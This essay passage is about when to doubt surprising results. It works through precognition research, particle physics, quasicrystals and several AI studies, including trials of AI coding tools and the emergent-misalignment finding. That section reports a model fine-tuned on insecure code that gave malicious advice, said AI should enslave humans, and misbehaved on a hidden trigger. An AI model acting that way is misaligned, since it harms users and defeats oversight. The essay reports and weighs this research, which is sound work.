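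LeBel and Peters also described a habit that amounts to defying data in secret. A researcher gets a positive result, tries a variation, and finds no effect. The researcher blames the new procedure, calls the study a failed pilot and leaves it unpublished, then keeps trying variations until one gives a positive result. Each rejection seems reasonable, but together they shield the theory from every unwelcome result.

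### The dogmatism paradox

Philosophers have an argument that seems to justify such behaviour. Gilbert Harman published it in 1973 and credited it to Saul Kripke. Applied to precognition, it runs as follows:

1. I know that people cannot sense the future.
2. If that is true, any evidence that they can is misleading, because it points towards something false.
3. I can see that this follows, so I know that any such evidence is misleading.
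4. I should ignore evidence that I know is misleading.
5. Therefore I should ignore all evidence that people can sense the future.

The conclusion is absurd, since it would let anyone who knows something stop listening, yet each step looks plausible.

Harman replied that the argument fails because new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before Bem published, a psychologist might have known that precognition was impossible, and so might have known that any future evidence for it would be misleading. But knowledge requires good justification, and strong enough contrary evidence would remove that justification. The psychologist would then no longer know that precognition was impossible or that the new evidence was misleading, and so would not be entitled to ignore it.

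Under this reply, a person can still defy the data, because one experiment may leave a well-founded belief almost as secure as before. But they have to count the result as evidence rather than discard it, as the paradox would allow.

### One vindicated defiance and one failure

Gell-Mann and Richard Feynman developed the 1957 theory that Gell-Mann remembered as contradicting seven experiments. It described the weak force, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay. They wrote that an experiment on the decay of helium-6 and some less accurate experiments were probably wrong. George Sudarshan and Robert Marshak, who had reached the same theory independently, listed four conflicting results and said that physicists should redo the experiments. New measurements soon agreed with the theory. One of the conflicting results had been the failure to find pions, which are short-lived particles, decaying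 into electrons. Physicists at CERN observed this decay in 1958.

This is much like the defiance Yudkowsky described, except that the theory was new, so its proponents could not appeal to a long record of success. They relied instead on its simplicity and its fit with the other data, but a theorist with a beautiful wrong idea could have made the same argument.

Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, was on the losing side of a similar dispute. In 1982 Dan Shechtman found that a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese scattered electrons in a pattern with tenfold symmetry. Crystallographers believed this was impossible, because no repeating unit with that symmetry can fill space. Pauling argued that the sample was made of ordinary cubic crystals that had grown together at angles and so produced the same pattern. In the terms of Yudkowsky's post, Pauling was closer to explaining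 the result away than to defying it, but he named a mechanism that others could test.

Pauling's first response was therefore reasonable. Other laboratories then found more of these materials, now called quasicrystals. By the late 1980s they had grown samples good enough for detailed X-ray studies, which persuaded most crystallographers. Pauling kept proposing new cubic structures to fit the new data, and he had not accepted quasicrystals when he died in 1994. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

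At first, an observer would have had trouble telling which of these eminent scientists to believe. We also can't tell from these two stories how often defiance succeeds. Pauling's is as much a selected case as Gell-Mann's, since people retell it because he was famous and the discovery he rejected earned a Nobel prize. Nobody has counted the theorists who rejected a result, turned out to be wrong and were forgotten. A public label such as "published but defied" would at least let researchers count them.

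### Checks on dogmatism

Defiers can protect themselves by saying in advance what would change their minds. Steven Novella, the editor of Science-Based Medicine, has said that he would accept psychic phenomena if research combined sound methods, statistical significance, an effect clearly larger than the noise and consistent independent replication. This is better than a promise to keep an open mind, but it leaves him to decide later how much of each is enough. The Transparent Psi Project, by contrast, announced before testing its first participant that three of its four tests would require a likelihood ratio of at least 25 in either direction.

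Welcome results need the same scrutiny as unwelcome ones. A sceptic who likes Galak's null results should ask whether the method could have detected an effect, especially since many participants were at home and might not have been paying attention. Galak and colleagues checked this by having 69 people online practise the words before the memory test, as in a normal experiment, and 68 of them remembered more of the practised words. The sceptic should also notice that 2,469 of the 3,289 participants came from one online study that was open to anybody. Without that study, the average effect across all the experiments becomes significant under a simple statistical model, though not under one that allows for real differences between studies. This does little to support precognition, but a sceptic would certainly have pointed out a similar weakness in Bem's evidence.

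The last check is to keep a record of past defiances and how they turned out. Someone who defies results only when 95% sure should be wrong about one time in twenty. If they have been wrong three times out of ten, they should be slower to defy the next result, because someone whose confidence was accurate would do that badly only about 1% of the time. The record should also include untested defiances, without counting them as successes.

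## Deciding whether to doubt a surprising AI result

Defying the data is justified when a result contradicts a well-supported theory, but not when it is merely surprising. People are often surprised because they had a hunch, or because they had never considered the question. One way to tell the difference is to ask what else would have to be false if the result were true. If neutrinos outran light, physicists would have to revise a theory that had passed a century of tests. Few surprising findings about AI contradict anything so well established.

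In May 2022 a commenter invoked Yudkowsky's post in an online discussion about whether anyone can predict how much a larger language model will improve on a given test. The commenter expected each score to follow an S-shaped curve as models grew, rising from near the level of guessing to near 100%. But scores on one debugging task jumped between a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 62 billion, then levelled off far below 100%. The commenter proposed treating the task as faulty and checking whether two-thirds of its questions were impossible to answer.

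This prior was only moderately strong. The commenter conceded that the S-curve idea might be wrong, or that three model sizes might be too few to show the curve. But the doubt was reasonable because it was specific and anyone could easily test it by reading the questions.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Becker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, economists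 had predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, machine-learning experts 38%, and the programmers themselves 24%. Even after finishing, the programmers thought AI had saved them 20%.

Earlier studies had mostly found that AI made programmers faster, but many had used artificial tasks. Nobody had a well-tested theory of how AI affects experts working on code they know very well. Someone who had given a slowdown a 1 in 10 chance had reason to be surprised, but that prior is far higher than the 1 in 900 that the worked example required to justify defying the data.

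The trial was also much stronger evidence against the forecasts than it was for a slowdown. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the confidence interval implies that "no effect" is about 2.2 standard errors from the result. If the true effect were zero, luck would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. The experts' forecasts are more than eight standard errors from the result, and the programmers' own forecast is more than five.

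METR later said its researchers had considered a headline about programmers overestimating their speedup, which they thought was the more robust conclusion and more likely to hold elsewhere. They headlined the slowdown instead because they trusted their measurement and thought that playing down the slowdown would mislead people if the researchers themselves were overestimating AI. The result was in tension with METR's earlier research on the length of tasks AI can complete, so the researchers were publicising evidence against their own expectations.

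Critics raised two kinds of doubt. The first is whether the 16 programmers really took longer with AI. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had little reason to hurry, but the rate was the same with and without AI. They also recorded their own times. One participant admitted holding back important tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. That would hide some of AI's benefits, but it would not turn a speedup on the remaining tasks into a slowdown.

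The other doubt is whether the result applies to anyone else. Emmett Shear, a technology executive, objected that only one of the 16 had more than a week's experience with Cursor, the code editor most of them used, and that this person had worked faster with AI. METR's researchers replied that most of the group had used language models for many hours, and that the data showed no speedup even when they left out each person's first eight AI tasks. Even if METR measured these 16 people perfectly, practised users could still work faster with AI.

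*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a statistical reanalysis from 2026, quantifies the two doubts. It borrows estimates from medicine and economics of how much results usually vary between trials. Allowing for that variation shrinks the estimated slowdown for METR's own participants by only one or two percentage points. But the probability that AI slowed programmers down on average across settings is only 66% to 79%. With the variation typical of economics, another trial could find anything from work taking 2.8 times as long to work going 2.4 times as fast. These ranges depend heavily on the borrowed estimates, because one trial can't show how much results vary between trials. Still, a person could accept the 19% slowdown and reasonably doubt that it held for programmers in general.

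METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR called the data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect, because people had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting their time.

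These problems probably hid some of the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were mostly of that kind, the true average was higher than 6%. But the second trial can't show whether the first was wrong, because both the tools and the participants had changed.

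Later evidence suggests that AI now speeds programmers up, though none of it repeats the original comparison. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The first trial had shown such self-reports to be unreliable, and METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It found that the tools raised coding productivity but that output rose by less, partly because colleagues took longer to review code that AI agents had helped to write. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Everyone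 in that pilot had AI, so it compared two models rather than work with and without AI.

Anyone who defied the 2025 measurement is therefore still waiting for a proper replication and may never get one. Those who accepted the measurement but doubted it would hold for other people and later tools have had more support.

### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a surprising result in *Emergent Misalignment*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user was not told about. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans.

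Before releasing the paper, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising they would find each one. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising. This was a good precaution, because once the paper was out, many people insisted they would have expected those results.

But although the result surprised the researchers, they had no theory that ruled it out. Nobody knew enough about how models generalise from their training to put its odds as low as one in a thousand, let alone one in a million. Yudkowsky did not defy the result, though he wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome". He said it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that models represent many kinds of good behaviour together, so that training against one affects the others. He also warned that the finding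 "could easily get yanked back in another week" if someone found a bug or a better explanation.

The original experiments had already made some bugs unlikely. Training on secure code did not cause the misbehaviour, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a security class. In another version, the model misbehaved only when a prompt contained a trigger that had accompanied the insecure code in training. A simple scoring fault would probably have affected all the versions alike.

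The choice of questions was a more serious weakness. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team selected for showing interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cited this gap as a sign of selection effects. They wrote 240 new prompts and repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models.

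GPT-4o again became more misaligned on all six of their tests. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the original team had found the effect in a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the effect usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. Stopping early enough to avoid the effect preserved 93% of that learning on average.

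*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a further limit in a 14-billion-parameter model. After training on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as educational. The contrast that had made the original result striking was missing, or even reversed. However, a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to good and bad answers, detected the expected difference at the first training step.

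Someone who rejected the finding outright in 2025 would have been wrong about GPT-4o. It would have been right to believe in the effect but distrust the 20% figure, and to wait to see which other models showed the effect.

### A welcome result that few people doubted

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a second-year doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that about a thousand materials scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after the company gave them an AI tool for designing new ones. The output of the best tenth reportedly rose by 81%. The Atlantic, The Wall Street Journal and Nature's news section covered the paper, and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, promoted it.

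In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive. Acemoglu also withdrew his support. Privacy law prevented MIT from publishing the findings of its inquiry, so outsiders still do not know whether the experiment happened.

A 44% gain from a new tool would be large but not absurd, so readers had no strong prior that justified defying the data. They did have good reasons to suspect a fault. The experiment had supposedly started years before the student began the doctorate. It was odd that a large company would run such an ambitious study and give the data to one student, and few firms fitted the description. Nearly every measure of success showed a clean, significant result, and the same tool had apparently worked on materials so different that specialists would not expect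 one method to handle them all.

An expert in computational materials science noticed the problems and reported them to Acemoglu, who alerted MIT. By then the paper had circulated for months and other researchers had cited it dozens of times. A physicist in the same field later admitted accepting it at face value. By contrast, critics began examining each participant's experience with the software almost as soon as METR's slowdown result appeared. Readers who hoped or expected AI to speed up science had less reason to look for faults in the MIT paper, but the rule about scrutinising welcome results as hard as unwelcome ones applied to them too.

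Once a study loses all credibility, its likelihood ratio is 1, because the reported result is equally probable whether or not the effect exists. Readers should return to whatever they believed before they saw the study, rather than conclude that AI fails to help materials scientists.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Most mathematicians already thought the hypothesis was true, so the relevant prior was the probability that a newly announced proof would be correct, which was very low. Thomas Stieltjes claimed a proof in 1885 but never published one.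 Claims by Louis de Branges in 2004 and Michael Atiyah in 2018 failed to convince other mathematicians, although both men had proved famous theorems.

If Alpöge had released an ordinary written proof, specialists would have been right to assume it contained a mistake until they had spent months looking for one. Instead he released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, reported that his own computer checks had confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

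Suppose that one announced proof in a thousand is correct, and that a faulty proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing several independent checks of this kind. A proof that passes then has odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Almost no experiment can move a belief that far, because possible faults limit how strong its evidence can be. The Lean check could because it made faults extremely improbable.

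Computer checking still leaves room for human error. The formal statement might differ from what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, or the proof might rely on an extra assumption. But the statement takes up only a few lines, and Lean can list a proof's assumptions, so people can check both without reading the other 17 million lines. They also don't need to trust Anthropic, which benefits from the publicity, or judge how well Claude reasons. By contrast, readers of the MIT paper had to trust that its data came from a real company, because they had no way to check.

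### Priors about AI expire

Relativity's long record of success is as relevant to a neutrino experiment today as it was in 2011. A record of what AI systems have failed to do becomes outdated much faster, because people soon stop using the models it describes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the records are becoming less reliable.

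Such a prior can weaken quickly. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that current models cannot do a certain task, and thinks each new generation has a 10% chance of being the first that can. After one release, the probability that the newest model can do it rises from 0.1% to about 10%. In the worked example, a positive result would then raise it to 84%. Someone who could reasonably defy such a result before the release may therefore have to take it seriously afterwards, even if nobody has published anything on the subject in between.

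Anyone defying a result about AI should therefore name the models and the date that their theory covers. They should also ask that the replication use the original model if it is still available. Otherwise a failed replication may only mean that the technology has changed, which is the problem with METR's second trial.

Some priors remain justified as AI improves because they aren't based on AI's past performance. For example, a report that a model can predict fair coin tosses deserves the same disbelief whichever model it is about.

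### Acting while in doubt

Doubting a safety warning does not justify ignoring it while waiting for the replication. Whether to take a precaution depends on the probability of harm, the size of the harm and the burden of the precaution. Someone who is 95% sure that a warning is wrong still gives it a 5% chance of being right. A precaution that would fully prevent the harm is then worth taking if the harm would be more than 20 times as great as the burden.

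Schreiber and Goldstein's replication appeared 15 months after the first report of emergent misalignment. Suppose that in the meantime a company wanted to train a model on its own code and doubted that the finding applied. Asking the trained model a few hundred unrelated questions before release would have cost very little, so it was worth doing even if the chance of trouble was only 5%. Cancelling the project would have cost far more, so the company could reasonably have wanted better evidence before doing that.

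This reasoning risks letting anyone demand burdensome precautions by describing a large enough disaster. The best protection is to scrutinize the probability as much as the harm. If the chance is one in 20,000, as it was for the defier in the worked example, the harm has to be 20,000 times as great as the burden of the precaution. Easy, reversible measures will usually pass this test before drastic ones do.

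Sometimes outsiders cannot run the replication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up the company's own research, which matters for safety because models could then improve faster than people can test them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessors estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Readers who doubt the figure can't check it themselves, so they have to decide how to respond to a possible doubling without knowing whether it is real.

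When a result can be replicated, doubters can get an answer sooner by funding the replication. A student complained online that several popular AI safety papers had proved hard to replicate and that one was mostly false, but declined to name it without time to write up the evidence. One reader objected that an accusation without examples was indistinguishable from noise. The student also suggested forming a team to check important papers, and two people who responded said they would contribute about $100,000 and $50,000.
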